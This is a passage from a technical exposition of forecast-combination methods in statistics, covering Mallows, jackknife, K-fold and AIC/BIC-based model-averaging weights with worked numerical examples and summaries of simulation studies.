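5. Multiply each model's forecast for the new case by its weight and add up.

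Step 4 uses the fact that the combination's residuals are $\hat Ew$ when the weights sum to one. The step is a quadratic programme: it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Standard software solves it.

Nested models require even less information. The inner product of two models' residual vectors equals the larger model's sum of squared residuals, so the thirteen inflation regressions require only thirteen such sums, thirteen parameter counts and the variance estimate. Chen and colleagues drop the requirement that the weights sum to one and reduce the problem to isotonic regression, which fits a sequence of numbers that must keep a given order. Computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of models.

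Mallows weights are harder to compute for long lists of models that are not nested. Feng, Liu and Okui (2020), in *On the sparsity of Mallows model averaging estimator*, averaged models with every subset of up to 15 regressors, counting an intercept that was always included. With 15 regressors there were 16,384 models, and quadratic programming took a median of more than 1,000 seconds. An algorithm that updates one weight at a time took about 100 seconds and used roughly a thirtieth of the memory. With more than 15 regressors, quadratic programming needed more than the 16 gigabytes of memory available. Averaging all 4,096 inflation regressions would therefore have been feasible, though the resulting weights would not necessarily have been accurate.

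### Why many weights are exactly zero

For nested models, the block form explains the zeros. Let $S_m$ be the fall in squared residuals when block $m$ enters, and let $v_m=\sigma^2(k_m-k_{m-1})$ be its noise, as before. Apart from a constant, the criterion is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[S_m(1-\gamma_m)^2+2v_m\gamma_m\big],$$

where $\gamma_m$ is the total weight on model $m$ and all larger models. Considered alone, each block after the first would get the factor $1-v_m/S_m$, or zero if $S_m<v_m$. But non-negative weights require the factors to decline along the list, and estimated factors often fail to do so even when the regressors are in the right order.

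Suppose the larger two of three nested models each add a block to the model before, and each block has noise of 2. If the squared residuals fall by 8 and then by 4, the factors are 0.75 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If they fall by 5 and then by 8 in another sample, the separate factors would be 0.6 and 0.75, but the second factor cannot exceed the first. The best permitted solution therefore treats the two blocks as one, with a factor of $1-4/13=0.69$. The weight on the middle model is the difference between the two factors, so it is zero, and the smallest and largest models get 0.31 and 0.69.

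A weak block at the end of the list also produces zero weights. If the falls are 8 and 1.5, the last factor is zero, so the largest model gets zero weight and the first two get 0.25 and 0.75. Both situations are common when the list adds one regressor at a time, because each fall then depends on a single noisy coefficient.

Feng and colleagues give a more general account that does not require the models to be nested. They write the Mallows problem as a lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients. The model weights take the place of the coefficients, and the penalty on each is proportional to the size of the model. A model gets weight only if its fitted values explain enough of what the other models leave unexplained to outweigh its penalty. The analogy is slightly misleading because non-negative weights that sum to one always have a total absolute size of one,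 so an equal penalty on every weight would change nothing. As with regression weights, the zeros come from the non-negativity constraint, and the Mallows penalty makes them more likely for large models.

In simulations with 500 observations, Feng and colleagues gave nine regressors non-zero coefficients and varied how many regressors the candidate models could use. More than 75% of over-fitted models received zero weight in every setting. Nearly all under-fitted models also received zero weight when 12 or 15 regressors were available. The correct model received zero weight more often as more regressors became available, because other models could predict almost as well.

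### Estimating the error variance

The penalty is only as good as the estimate of $\sigma^2$. The usual choice is the variance estimate from the largest model,

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{RSS_M}{n-k_M},\qquad E\,\hat\sigma^2=\sigma^2+\frac{a_M}{n-k_M}.$$

If the largest model omits nothing, its squared bias $a_M$ is zero and the variance estimate is unbiased. Otherwise the estimate includes the omitted part of the conditional mean as if it were noise, which makes the penalty too heavy and moves weight to smaller models.

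In the running example the larger model has a squared bias of 4 and 44 residual degrees of freedom, so the expected variance estimate is 1.09 instead of 1. If the difference in squared residuals equals its expected value, this raises the weight on the smaller model only from 0.33 to 0.36. Now suppose both models also omitted another predictor that added 40 to each squared bias. The oracle weight would stay at one third, because it depends only on the difference between the biases. But the expected variance estimate would be 2, twice the true variance, and the weight on the smaller model would rise to two thirds. The combination would then have the same risk as the larger model alone, so the error in the variance estimate would cancel the gain from averaging.

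Adding regressors to the largest model reduces this bias but leaves fewer observations for estimating the variance. With normal errors and no omitted predictors, the standard deviation of $\hat\sigma^2$ is $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(n-k_M)}$. This is about 10% of the true variance for 200 quarters of inflation and 13 coefficients, and 47% for Breiman's 20 observations and a tenth-degree polynomial. In the two-model formula, any percentage error in $\hat\sigma^2$ causes an equal percentage error in the weight on the smaller model until that weight reaches its cap.

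Hansen proves that the estimate converges to $\sigma^2$ if the number of coefficients in the large model goes to infinity while its ratio to the sample size goes to zero. This rules out both problems in the limit but doesn't determine how many regressors a forecaster should include in a given sample. Peng's *Mallows-type model averaging* gives a bound, valid for any sample size, on how far the risk can exceed the oracle's. One term in the bound is proportional to the expected absolute error of $\hat\sigma^2$ times the number of coefficients in the largest candidate. A poor variance estimate may therefore be most harmful when the list includes very large models.

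Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist model averaging for threshold models*, raise two further objections. Relying on the largest model places too much confidence in a single model, which is odd in a method designed to avoid that, and there may not be a unique largest model. Their threshold regressions have coefficients that change when some variable crosses a cut-off, so models with different cut-offs can have equally many coefficients. They replace $\sigma^2$ with the mean squared residual of the combination itself and minimise

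$$\|y-\hat\mu(w)\|^2\left(1+\frac{2k(w)}{n}\right).$$

This avoids picking a reference model but does not remove the bias. In the running example, the expected value of this criterion is lowest at a weight of 0.27 on the smaller model, a little below the oracle's 0.33. With the extra omitted predictor, the minimum moves to 0.53, which is better than two thirds but still well above the oracle weight, because the residuals of every combination contain the omitted predictor. In simulations where ordinary Mallows weights were also available, Gao and colleagues found that their criterion performed only marginally better than common alternatives. Its main advantage is that it works when there is no unique largest model.

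### Hansen's simulations

Hansen's 2007 simulations tested Mallows weights with infinitely many relevant regressors, so that every candidate is misspecified. The coefficients are

$$\theta_j=c\sqrt{2\alpha}\,j^{-\alpha-1/2}.$$

The first regressor is a constant, and the other regressors and the errors are independent standard normal variables. A higher $\alpha$ makes the coefficients decline faster, and $c$ sets the population $R^2$, the share of variation that the regressors explain. Hansen used $\alpha$ of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, values of $R^2$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and sample sizes of 50, 150, 400 and 1,000. For those sample sizes, the nested list contained 11, 16, 22 and 30 models.

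For each setting, Hansen averaged the squared error over 100,000 simulated samples and divided the average by the risk of the best single model. He compared Mallows averaging with selection by AIC, selection by the Mallows criterion, and averaging with smoothed AIC and smoothed BIC weights, which are proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{AIC}/2)$ and $\exp(-\mathrm{BIC}/2)$.

The two selection methods had similar risk, and smoothed AIC did better than AIC selection. Mallows averaging did better than smoothed AIC, except with $\alpha=1.5$ and large samples, where the two were almost equal. In many settings its relative risk was below one, so the Mallows average predicted better than the best single model on the list, even though it had to estimate its weights.

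Smoothed BIC was sometimes better still, with lower risk than Mallows averaging when both the sample and $R^2$ were small. Its relative performance improved when the coefficients declined quickly, and the difference was large with 50 observations and $\alpha=1.5$. As the sample grew, however, the relative risk of smoothed BIC rose while that of Mallows averaging fell, and smoothed BIC performed poorly in many settings.

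The size of the coefficients explains this pattern. With 50 observations, $\alpha=1.5$ and an $R^2$ of 0.1, the constant has a signal of about 17, compared with noise of 1. The second regressor has a signal of about 1, the third 0.2, and the rest almost none. The best forecast therefore uses little beyond the first two regressors. BIC's penalty is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, per coefficient, compared with 2 for AIC, so BIC concentrates the weight on small models. Mallows weights adapt to the sample and sometimes give weight to blocks that only appear useful.

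With 1,000 observations, $\alpha=0.5$ and an $R^2$ of 0.5, regressor $j$ has a signal of about $1{,}000/j^2$, so all thirty regressors have more signal than noise. BIC's penalty is now 6.9 per coefficient, and it tends to select only about the first thirteen regressors. A model of that size has a risk of roughly 87, compared with 63 for the model with all thirty.

Hansen reports that other distributions for the regressors and errors gave similar results. The design still favours Mallows averaging because all the errors have the same variance and the regressors enter in their true order of importance. A forecaster ranking inflation predictors could not count on either condition.

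## Jackknife weights and errors of unequal variance

If inflation was harder to predict in the 1970s than in the 1990s, a regression fitted to both decades has errors with different variances (heteroskedasticity). Least squares is still usable, but the Mallows penalty can be badly wrong. Hansen and Racine's jackknife weights need neither a penalty nor an estimate of the error variance.

### Where counting coefficients fails

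The Mallows penalty offsets the noise that the fit absorbs, so it should equal the expected value of $2e'P(w)e$. Write $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of error $i$, and let $\Omega$ be the matrix with these variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$E\big[e'P(w)e\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(P(w)\Omega\big)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{mi}\sigma_i^2 .$$

Here $h_{mi}$, the $i$-th diagonal entry of $P_m$, is the leverage of observation $i$ in model $m$. If outcome $i$ rises by one, its fitted value rises by $h_{mi}$. Observations with unusual predictor values have high leverage.

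Liu, Okui and Yoshimura (2013), in *Generalized Least Squares Model Averaging*, derived a criterion whose penalty is twice a trace of this form, and showed that its expected value is the risk plus a constant. Hansen's penalty uses $\sigma^2k(w)$ instead of the trace. The two penalties agree if all the variances are equal, because the leverages in model $m$ add up to $k_m$. They also agree if the leverages within each model are equal and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance. Otherwise, Hansen's penalty is too small when the noisy observations have high leverage, and too large when they have low leverage.

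In the running example with 100 observations, suppose that 20 have an error variance of 3 and the other 80 have a variance of 0.5, so the average is still 1. Suppose also that the larger model's four extra regressors take values four times as large in the noisy cases. Those cases then have 80% of the leverage that the extra regressors add, and the noise in the added block is $3.2\times3+0.8\times0.5=10$ instead of 4.

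With a signal of 8 in that block, the oracle weight on the smaller model is $10/18$, or 0.56. The expected difference in squared residuals is also 18, but the Mallows formula still has 4 in the numerator and gives a weight of 0.22. The larger model now has a risk of 16, compared with 14 for the smaller one, yet it gets 78% of the weight. The Mallows combination has a risk of 12.4, compared with 10.4 for the oracle combination.

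### Predicting each observation without itself

The jackknife, or leave-one-out cross-validation, removes observation $i$, fits model $m$ to the remaining $n-1$ observations, and predicts $y_i$ from that fit. Repeating this for all $n$ observations and $M$ models would take $nM$ regressions, but with least squares the same predictions can be computed from one full-sample fit of each model.

Call the leave-one-out prediction $\tilde y_i$. If we put observation $i$ back with $\tilde y_i$ as its outcome, it lies exactly on the fitted line, so the fit does not change. Its fitted value is therefore $\tilde y_i$. But changing the outcome from $y_i$ to $\tilde y_i$ lowers the full-sample fitted value $\hat y_i$ by $h_{mi}(y_i-\tilde y_i)$, so $\tilde y_i=\hat y_i-h_{mi}(y_i-\tilde y_i)$. Rearranging gives the leave-one-out error,

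$$\tilde e_{mi}=y_i-\tilde y_i=\frac{\hat e_{mi}}{1-h_{mi}},$$

where $\hat e_{mi}$ is the ordinary residual. For example, suppose five outcomes have a mean of 10 and one of them is 14. Its residual from the mean is 4 and its leverage is 1/5, so the formula gives an error of 5. The other four outcomes do indeed average 9.

The next step is to put the errors of model $m$ in column $m$ of a matrix $\tilde E$ and compute the cross-products $S=\tilde E'\tilde E$. Because the weights sum to one, the combination's leave-one-out errors are $\tilde Ew$. Jackknife weights minimise their sum of squares,

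$$CV(w)=w'Sw ,$$

over non-negative weights that sum to one. This is a quadratic programme like the Mallows problem, but without the linear penalty term. The forecaster then applies the weights to the models fitted to the full sample.

With two models and no binding constraint, the weight on the first is

$$\hat w_1=\frac{S_{22}-S_{12}}{S_{11}+S_{22}-2S_{12}} .$$

This is the Bates–Granger formula, with leave-one-out errors in place of a record of past forecast errors.

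In the running example with equal variances and 100 observations, the expected residual sums of squares are 110 and 98. If leverages are equal within each model, they are 0.02 in the smaller and 0.06 in the larger. The two models' residual vectors have an inner product of 98 on average, because the models are nested. The expected cross-products are therefore

$$S_{11}=\frac{110}{0.98^2}=114.5,\qquad S_{22}=\frac{98}{0.94^2}=110.9,\qquad S_{12}=\frac{98}{0.98\times0.94}=106.4,$$

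and the weight on the smaller model is about 0.36, close to the oracle's 0.33. The same calculation for the example with unequal variances gives about 0.59, compared with an oracle weight of 0.56 and a Mallows weight of 0.22. (That figure assumes a symmetric arrangement of the regressors, with the bias that both models share spread evenly over the observations.)

### Why there is no penalty

The combination's leave-one-out predictions can be written as $\tilde P(w)y$. All the diagonal entries of $\tilde P(w)$ are zero, since $y_i$ has no part in its own prediction. The term that the Mallows penalty has to correct is therefore already zero on average:

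$$E\big[e'\tilde P(w)e\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde P(w)\Omega\big)=0 .$$

For fixed weights, the expected value of $CV(w)$ equals the risk of the leave-one-out predictions plus the sum of the error variances, and that sum does not depend on $w$. This holds for any set of variances, so the forecaster does not have to estimate them.

The risk of the leave-one-out predictions is slightly higher than the ordinary risk because each fit uses one fewer observation. In the example with equal variances, it is 14.5 instead of 14 for the smaller model and 10.9 instead of 10 for the larger. The increase is greater for the larger model, so the jackknife puts slightly more weight on the smaller model than the oracle does. If the squared biases stay the same, the jackknife weight on the smaller model is 0.38 with 50 observations and approaches one third as the sample grows.

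As with the Mallows criterion, the minimised value of $CV(w)$ makes the final forecast look too accurate.

### Hansen and Racine's experiments

Hansen and Racine's simulations use the same infinite list of declining coefficients as Hansen's 2007 study, with samples of 25 to 100 observations and 9 to 14 nested models. They compare jackknife averaging with Mallows averaging and with selection by AIC, BIC and leave-one-out cross-validation. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 in one version and the square of the second regressor (the first after the constant) in the other.

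Jackknife averaging had the lowest risk throughout, whether the error variances were equal or unequal. Its lead over Mallows averaging was small when the variances were equal and disappeared as the sample grew. The lead was much larger when the variances were unequal, especially when the regressors explained little of the outcome.

The Mallows penalty performs poorly in the second design because the noisiest observations are also those with the most leverage on the second coefficient. The average error variance is 3, but in large samples estimating that coefficient adds about 15 to the risk, since the sixth moment of a standard normal variable is 15. The penalty would have performed much better if the variances had been unrelated to the regressors. Hansen and Racine report similar results for other forms of heteroskedasticity, but the published figures show only this form and only the slowest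 of three rates of decline in the coefficients.

Hansen and Racine also predicted the logarithm of hourly earnings for 526 people in the 1976 US Current Population Survey, using two lists of models. The first contained thirty models, from a constant alone to a regression with 30 coefficients. The second contained eleven models based on sex, marital status, education, experience and job tenure. These ranged from models with a single predictor to a model with 64 coefficients, including cubic terms and interactions. Hansen and Racine split the sample at random 1,000 times, fitted the models to one part and predicted earnings in the other. The table gives the median squared prediction error of other methods divided by that of jackknife averaging, so figures above 1 favour the jackknife.

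| People in the training sample | Mallows, thirty models | BIC selection, thirty models | Mallows, eleven models | BIC selection, eleven models | Leave-one-out selection, eleven models |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 4.46 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

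Mallows weights did very badly in one case, with eleven models and 100 people. Hansen and Racine suggest that the weights are sensitive to the estimate of $\sigma^2$, and that estimating it from a large model may not be good enough. They leave the matter for further study.

This is probably only part of the explanation. With 36 residual degrees of freedom and normal errors of equal variance, the variance estimate has a standard deviation of about 24% of the true value, which seems too small to make the prediction error more than four times as large. Another likely cause is that the Mallows criterion estimates error at the predictor values in the training sample, while the experiment tests predictions for other people. A cubic with many interactions can fit 100 people closely and still give absurd predictions for someone with unusually long tenure. Leave-one-out errors reveal this because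 each one comes from predicting a person excluded from the fit. The average leverage in the largest model is 0.64, and at that leverage the leave-one-out error is 2.8 times the residual.

With the eleven-model list, selecting one model by BIC or by leave-one-out cross-validation predicted about as well as jackknife averaging at every sample size, so these results give little reason to average rather than select. With the thirty-model list, averaging clearly beat selection only when the training sample had 100 people.

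### Repairing the penalty, or the regressions

A forecaster who prefers to keep the Mallows criterion can estimate the trace, as Liu and Okui (2013) did in *Heteroscedasticity‐robust C(p) model averaging*, by replacing the unknown variances with squared residuals from a preliminary regression. A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of one error's variance, but the penalty depends only on a leverage-weighted sum of them, which can be accurate in a large sample.

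This repair is closely related to the jackknife. For a single model with small leverages, $1/(1-h_{mi})^2$ is approximately $1+2h_{mi}$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde e_{mi}^{\,2}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat e_{mi}^{\,2}+2\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_{mi}\hat e_{mi}^{\,2}.$$

The last term is the trace penalty with the model's own squared residuals as variance estimates. The approximation fails at high leverage. At a leverage of 0.5, the jackknife multiplies the squared residual by 4, while the approximation multiplies it by 2. The Liu–Okui penalty still depends on a preliminary regression, and the wage data show how much trouble a large preliminary regression might cause.

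Both methods combine ordinary least-squares fits, which give noisy observations as much influence as precise ones. Liu and colleagues argued for changing the fits as well, using generalised least squares, which weights each observation by the inverse of its error variance. In the example with unequal variances, this would reduce the noise in the added block from 10 to 6.

Liu and colleagues proved that averages of such fits are asymptotically optimal, even with estimated variances, provided that the variances depend on a few parameters that can be estimated at the usual rate. The square of the number of coefficients in the largest model must also become small relative to $n$. In the inflation example, which has 13 coefficients and 200 quarters, that square is 169, which is not small relative to 200. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, averaging these fits had lower risk than jackknife or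 Liu–Okui averaging when variances differed, and did about as well as Mallows averaging when they were equal.

When every model is wrong, reweighting can increase squared bias. Ordinary least squares finds the combination of a model's regressors closest to the true conditional means in unweighted distance, and a weighted fit generally gives a different combination. Reweighting helps only if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

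### Stacking and K-fold weights

After submitting their paper, Hansen and Racine learned that Wolpert in 1992 and Breiman in 1996 had already proposed choosing combination weights by cross-validation. Wolpert's method, stacked generalisation, trains several prediction methods, collects their predictions for cases left out of the training data, and trains a further method to combine those predictions. Breiman used a linear combination with non-negative coefficients and applied it to regression trees, subset regressions and ridge regressions. Wolpert and Breiman relied on experiments for evidence, and Hansen and Racine added a theory of optimality.

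Jackknife averaging is thus stacking with linear regressions and weights that sum to one. It is also a constrained version of Granger and Ramanathan's regression, with leave-one-out predictions as the forecasts. Breiman required the weights to be non-negative but not to sum to one. Ting and Witten (1999) describe non-negativity as crucial for making his stacked regressions predict better than the single best predictor.

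Leaving out one observation at a time can be very slow for methods without a leverage shortcut. $K$-fold cross-validation divides the sample into $K$ groups and predicts each group from models fitted to the others, so each model needs only $K$ extra fits. But each fit uses a smaller sample. With five groups, each fit in the running example uses 80 observations instead of 100, which increases the estimation noise by at least a quarter and moves the weight on the smaller model to roughly 0.4. With two groups, the weight would be about a half.

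This distortion disappears in large samples if the noise becomes negligible compared with the bias. Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Model averaging prediction by K-fold cross-validation*, proved that $K$-fold weights attain the lowest possible prediction risk asymptotically when all candidates are misspecified. If some candidates are correct, their weights sum to one in the limit. The results cover a broad class of likelihood-type models, and they applied the method to credit card defaults.

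Another way to save time is to approximate each leave-one-out fit without solving the estimation problem again. Chen, Liao and Xu (2026), in *An Efficient Jackknife Model Averaging Method*, did this for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They proved that their weights converge to the exact leave-one-out weights under certain conditions, and that the average is asymptotically optimal when every model is misspecified. Their method also screens out some candidates first, because even a fast criterion is of limited use when there are too many models.

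### Other losses and whole distributions

With cross-validation, the forecaster can score the left-out predictions using whatever loss matters in the application, not just squared error. A Mallows penalty would need a new derivation for each loss. Yu, Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Unified optimal model averaging with a general loss function based on cross-validation*, developed a theory for a wide class of losses. Their examples include repeated yes-or-no or count outcomes for the same person, where the method leaves out all of that person's observations together.

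Yu and colleagues proved asymptotic optimality when all the models are misspecified and the lowest attainable risk grows fast enough with the sample size. When some models are exactly correct and the errors of the others do not shrink to zero, the correct models receive all the weight in the limit. The theory allows dependent observations and a growing number of models. They also proved that a second-order approximation to the leave-one-out fits is asymptotically equivalent to computing them exactly.

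Asymmetric losses are useful when forecasting too low costs more than forecasting too high, or the reverse. Gu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions*, used the loss

$$\rho(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{u\le0\}\big|\,|u|^p,\qquad p=1\text{ or }2,$$

where $u$ is the outcome minus the forecast and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{u\le0\}$ equals one when the forecast is not too low. With $\tau=0.7$, a forecast that is too low costs 2.3 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If $p=1$, the best forecast is the 70th percentile of the outcome. If $p=2$, it is an expectile, an asymmetric version of the mean. Gu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Tsuchiya, which found that the Japanese government's growth forecasts were consistent with $\tau=0.7$.

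These regressions have no simple leave-one-out formula, so the method uses a fixed number of groups. It finds the weights by linear programming when $p=1$ and quadratic programming when $p=2$.

The optimality theorem of Gu and colleagues concerns excess prediction error, the error beyond what a forecaster who knew the truth would still make. Several earlier papers used total error, which gives a weaker result. If the unavoidable error is 100 and the excess is 1 for the best combination and 2 for the chosen one, the ratio of total errors is 102/101, or about 1.01, while the ratio of excess errors is 2. The stronger theorem assumes that every model is misspecified, that observations are independent, and that errors have sixteen finite moments, which excludes many heavy-tailed distributions.

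*Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models* extends averaging to models that produce random samples of an outcome, such as an image or a passage of text, for a given input. Each generator's weight is the probability of drawing a sample from it, so the average is a mixture of the generators' distributions, not a blend of images or sentences.

Many generators provide no formula for the probability of an outcome, which rules out likelihood-based weights. The method instead uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions through a function $k(y,y')$ measuring how similar two outcomes are. If $Y,Y'$ are real outcomes and $\tilde Y,\tilde Y'$ are generated ones, all drawn independently for the same input, the squared discrepancy is

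$$E\,k(Y,Y')-2E\,k(Y,\tilde Y)+E\,k(\tilde Y,\tilde Y').$$

The first term does not depend on the weights, so the forecaster can ignore it. If the weights are the same for every input, the rest is quadratic in them, and minimising it is again a quadratic programme. A second version uses a neural network to vary the weights with the input, since one generator may be better for some inputs and worse for others.

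For both versions, the paper proves that the estimated weights asymptotically achieve the lowest attainable discrepancy, on both observed and new inputs, and approach the set of best weights. The observed outcomes in the criterion may also have trained the generators, so the method is not cross-validation. For new inputs, the proof replaces leaving observations out with the assumption that removing one training observation changes each fitted generator very little. This assumption may be hard to check for a large neural network.

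### High leverage and correlated errors

Hansen and Racine's theorem requires the largest leverage in any candidate model to approach zero as the sample grows. A forecaster can easily violate this condition, for example by including a dummy variable for a single exceptional quarter in an inflation regression. That quarter then has a leverage of one and a residual of zero, so the shortcut for computing leave-one-out residuals divides zero by zero. The leave-one-out prediction for that quarter does not exist, because no other quarter contains any information about the dummy's coefficient.

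Even a leverage of 0.9 multiplies the squared residual by 100, and one such observation can largely determine the weights. The large error may show that the model predicts unusual cases badly, or it may be an accident of one data point. The average leverage can hide the problem, so a forecaster should check the largest value in each model.

Outliers in the outcome are a separate problem, because squared error magnifies them both in fitting the models and in choosing the weights. You, Wang and Zou used leave-one-out weights to average regression estimators that limit the influence of outliers, and proved that the method is asymptotically optimal for final prediction error. If that measure includes the unavoidable error, the reservation about total error applies to their result too.

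The argument for omitting the penalty holds when errors have unequal variances, but not when they are correlated. If errors in neighbouring quarters are correlated, $\Omega$ has non-zero off-diagonal entries and $\mathrm{tr}(\tilde P(w)\Omega)$ is generally not zero. With positive correlation, a flexible model can fit the errors in the quarters on either side of the omitted one and so predict part of the omitted quarter's error. The model then looks more accurate than it will be in a real forecast.

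Hansen and Racine proved their theorem only for random samples. They expected the method to work for time-series regressions whose errors cannot be predicted from the past, but thought this would be hard to prove. Forecasts of inflation over the next year, made every quarter, fail that condition because their errors overlap, so the forecaster would have to leave out neighbouring quarters as well.

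## Weights from AIC and BIC

Mallows and jackknife weights minimise an estimate of the combination's error. An older method skips the minimisation. It gives each model a score and turns the scores into weights with a fixed formula. The usual scores are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\mathrm{AIC}_m=-2\ln\hat L_m+2K_m,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}_m=-2\ln\hat L_m+K_m\ln n .$$

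Here $K_m$ is the number of estimated parameters, and $\hat L_m$ is the maximised likelihood, the highest probability (or density) that the model can give to the observed data. Lower scores are better. The smoothed weights are

$$w_m=\frac{\exp(-\mathrm{IC}_m/2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(-\mathrm{IC}_j/2)},$$

with AIC or BIC in place of IC. Only differences between scores matter. A model that scores 2 points worse than another gets 37% of the other's weight, and one that scores 10 points worse gets 0.7%.

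For least squares with normal errors, $-2\ln\hat L_m$ is, up to a constant, $RSS_m/\sigma^2$ if the variance is known and $n\ln(RSS_m/n)$ if each model estimates it. With a known variance, AIC is therefore the Mallows criterion for a single model divided by $\sigma^2$, again up to a constant.

AIC penalises large models too lightly in small samples. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, recommend adding $2K(K+1)/(n-K-1)$ to AIC unless $n$ is more than about 40 times the $K$ of the largest model. The largest inflation regression has 14 parameters, counting the error variance, so the sample of 200 quarters is well below that threshold. The correction cuts that regression's weight relative to the constant-only model to a third of its uncorrected value.

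### What the weights were meant to measure

AIC estimates how far a model is from the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes have density $f$ and the model's density is $g$, the divergence is

$$\int f(y)\ln\frac{f(y)}{g(y)}\,dy ,$$

the average amount by which the true log density of an outcome exceeds the model's. The part involving only $f$ is the same for every model, so comparing models requires only an estimate of the average of $\ln g$ over new data. The maximised log-likelihood is too high an estimate, because the same data fitted the model. Akaike showed that in large samples, and for reasonably good models, the excess is about $K$. Subtracting $K$ and multiplying by $-2$ gives AIC, so $\exp(-\mathrm{AIC}/2)$ is the likelihood after a discount of $e^{-K}$ for fitting.

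Hansen traces the use of these discounted likelihoods as weights to Akaike's *A Bayesian extension of the minimum AIC procedure of autoregressive model fitting* (1979). As the title suggests, Akaike offered a Bayesian alternative to picking the autoregression with the lowest AIC.

In *Model selection* (1997), Buckland, Burnham and Augustin instead wanted inference to include the uncertainty from choosing a model with the same data. Their standard error for an averaged estimate is therefore larger when the models give different estimates. Their examples included bird counts and estimates of animal abundance.

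Burnham and Anderson (2002) named the quantities Akaike weights and interpreted each as the weight of evidence that its model is the closest in the set to the truth, in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one of their examples, the best of seven models has a weight of only 0.43, so another sample could easily favour a different model. Honest standard errors and a measure of evidence are both sensible aims, but neither requires calculating the combination's prediction error.

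### BIC weights as posterior probabilities

Smoothed BIC weights can be interpreted more directly, as approximations to the models' posterior probabilities when their prior probabilities are equal. To find the probability of the data under a model, a Bayesian averages the likelihood over the prior distribution of the parameters. As $n$ grows, the likelihood becomes negligible except within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of each estimate, so only about that fraction of each parameter's prior range contributes. The average is then roughly $\hat L\,n^{-K/2}$, and $-2$ times its logarithm is BIC.

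The BIC approximation drops a potentially large factor that depends on the prior but not on $n$. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a coefficient whose estimate probably lies between $-1$ and 1. Widening its normal prior from a scale of 10 to one of 100 hardly affects the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. Because BIC leaves out the prior, its weights don't show how strongly the posterior probabilities they approximate depend on it.

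AIC weights are also approximate posterior probabilities, but under an unusual prior. Burnham and Anderson show that a model's prior probability must be proportional to $\exp(\tfrac12K\ln n-K)$. With 200 quarters of data, each added coefficient multiplies the prior probability by $\sqrt{200}/e$, or 5.2. Among the thirteen nested inflation regressions, the largest has 81% of the prior probability, about 390 million times as much as the constant-only model.

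*Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006), a Bayesian critique, objects that the priors implied by AIC strongly favour complex models. Burnham and Anderson call their prior "savvy" and defend its dependence on the sample size, because more data can support more parameters. Their prior concerns which fitted model will be closest to the truth, which can change with the sample size, while the critique is concerned with which model is true, and a prior belief about that should not depend on how much data is collected. A forecaster can choose combination weights without either probability.

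### Smoothed weights in the running example

In the running example with $\sigma^2=1$ known and 100 observations, the expected residual sums of squares are 110 for the two-coefficient model and 98 for the six-coefficient model, so the expected scores are

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Smoothed weight on the smaller |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIC | 114.0 | 110.0 | 0.12 |
| BIC | 119.2 | 125.6 | 0.96 |

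The four extra coefficients reduce the squared residuals by 12. The penalty for them is 8 in AIC and 18.4 in BIC, so AIC is lower for the larger model and BIC is lower for the smaller one. If the forecaster held these weights fixed, the combination would have a risk of 9.2 with the AIC weights and 13.4 with BIC's, compared with 8.67 for the oracle.

In practice the weights vary with the data. For normal errors, numerical integration gives risks of about 10.5 for smoothed AIC and 12.7 for smoothed BIC. Smoothed AIC has lower risk than Mallows selection (11.4), but higher risk than Mallows averaging (9.6) and slightly higher risk than always using the larger model. Smoothed BIC does better than its fixed weight would, because some weight moves to the larger model when that model reduces the squared residuals by an unusually large amount.

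The exponential is what makes smoothed AIC overreact. The oracle's odds on the larger model are $(a_1-a_2)/[\sigma^2(k_2-k_1)]$, which is 2 to 1 here. At the expected scores, the odds from smoothed AIC are

$$\exp\left\{\frac12\left[\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sigma^2}-(k_2-k_1)\right]\right\},$$

or 7.4 to 1. The two rules agree on even odds when the models have equal risk. But if the difference in squared bias doubled from 8 to 16, the oracle's odds would only double to 4 to 1, while those of smoothed AIC would rise to about 400 to 1.

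### Scoring models one at a time

A gentler function of the scores would not solve the main problem, which is that a score describes one model and the error of a combination also depends on how the models' errors move together. For any two models,

$$R(w)=w^2R_1+(1-w)^2R_2+2w(1-w)R_{12},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their separate risks and $R_{12}$ is the expected inner product of their errors. In the running example these are 14, 10 and 6. Consider two other models with the same separate risks but an $R_{12}$ of 0. The best weight on the first would be 0.42 instead of 0.33. If $R_{12}$ were 10, the best weight would be zero. The expected AIC scores are 114 and 110 in all three cases, so smoothed AIC would treat them alike.

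AIC weights show the same weakness when the list includes exact copies of a model. If the smaller model appears twice, its total AIC weight at the expected scores rises from 0.12 to 0.21. With ten copies on the list it is 0.58, and with a hundred it is 0.93, which gives a risk of 13.0. The second copy helps here because the smaller model's weight was too low to begin with, but a second copy of the larger model would have lowered that weight further. The copies add no new forecast, so the best combination stays the same. Mallows and jackknife weights also give the same combined forecast as before, although the split of weight between identical models becomes arbitrary.

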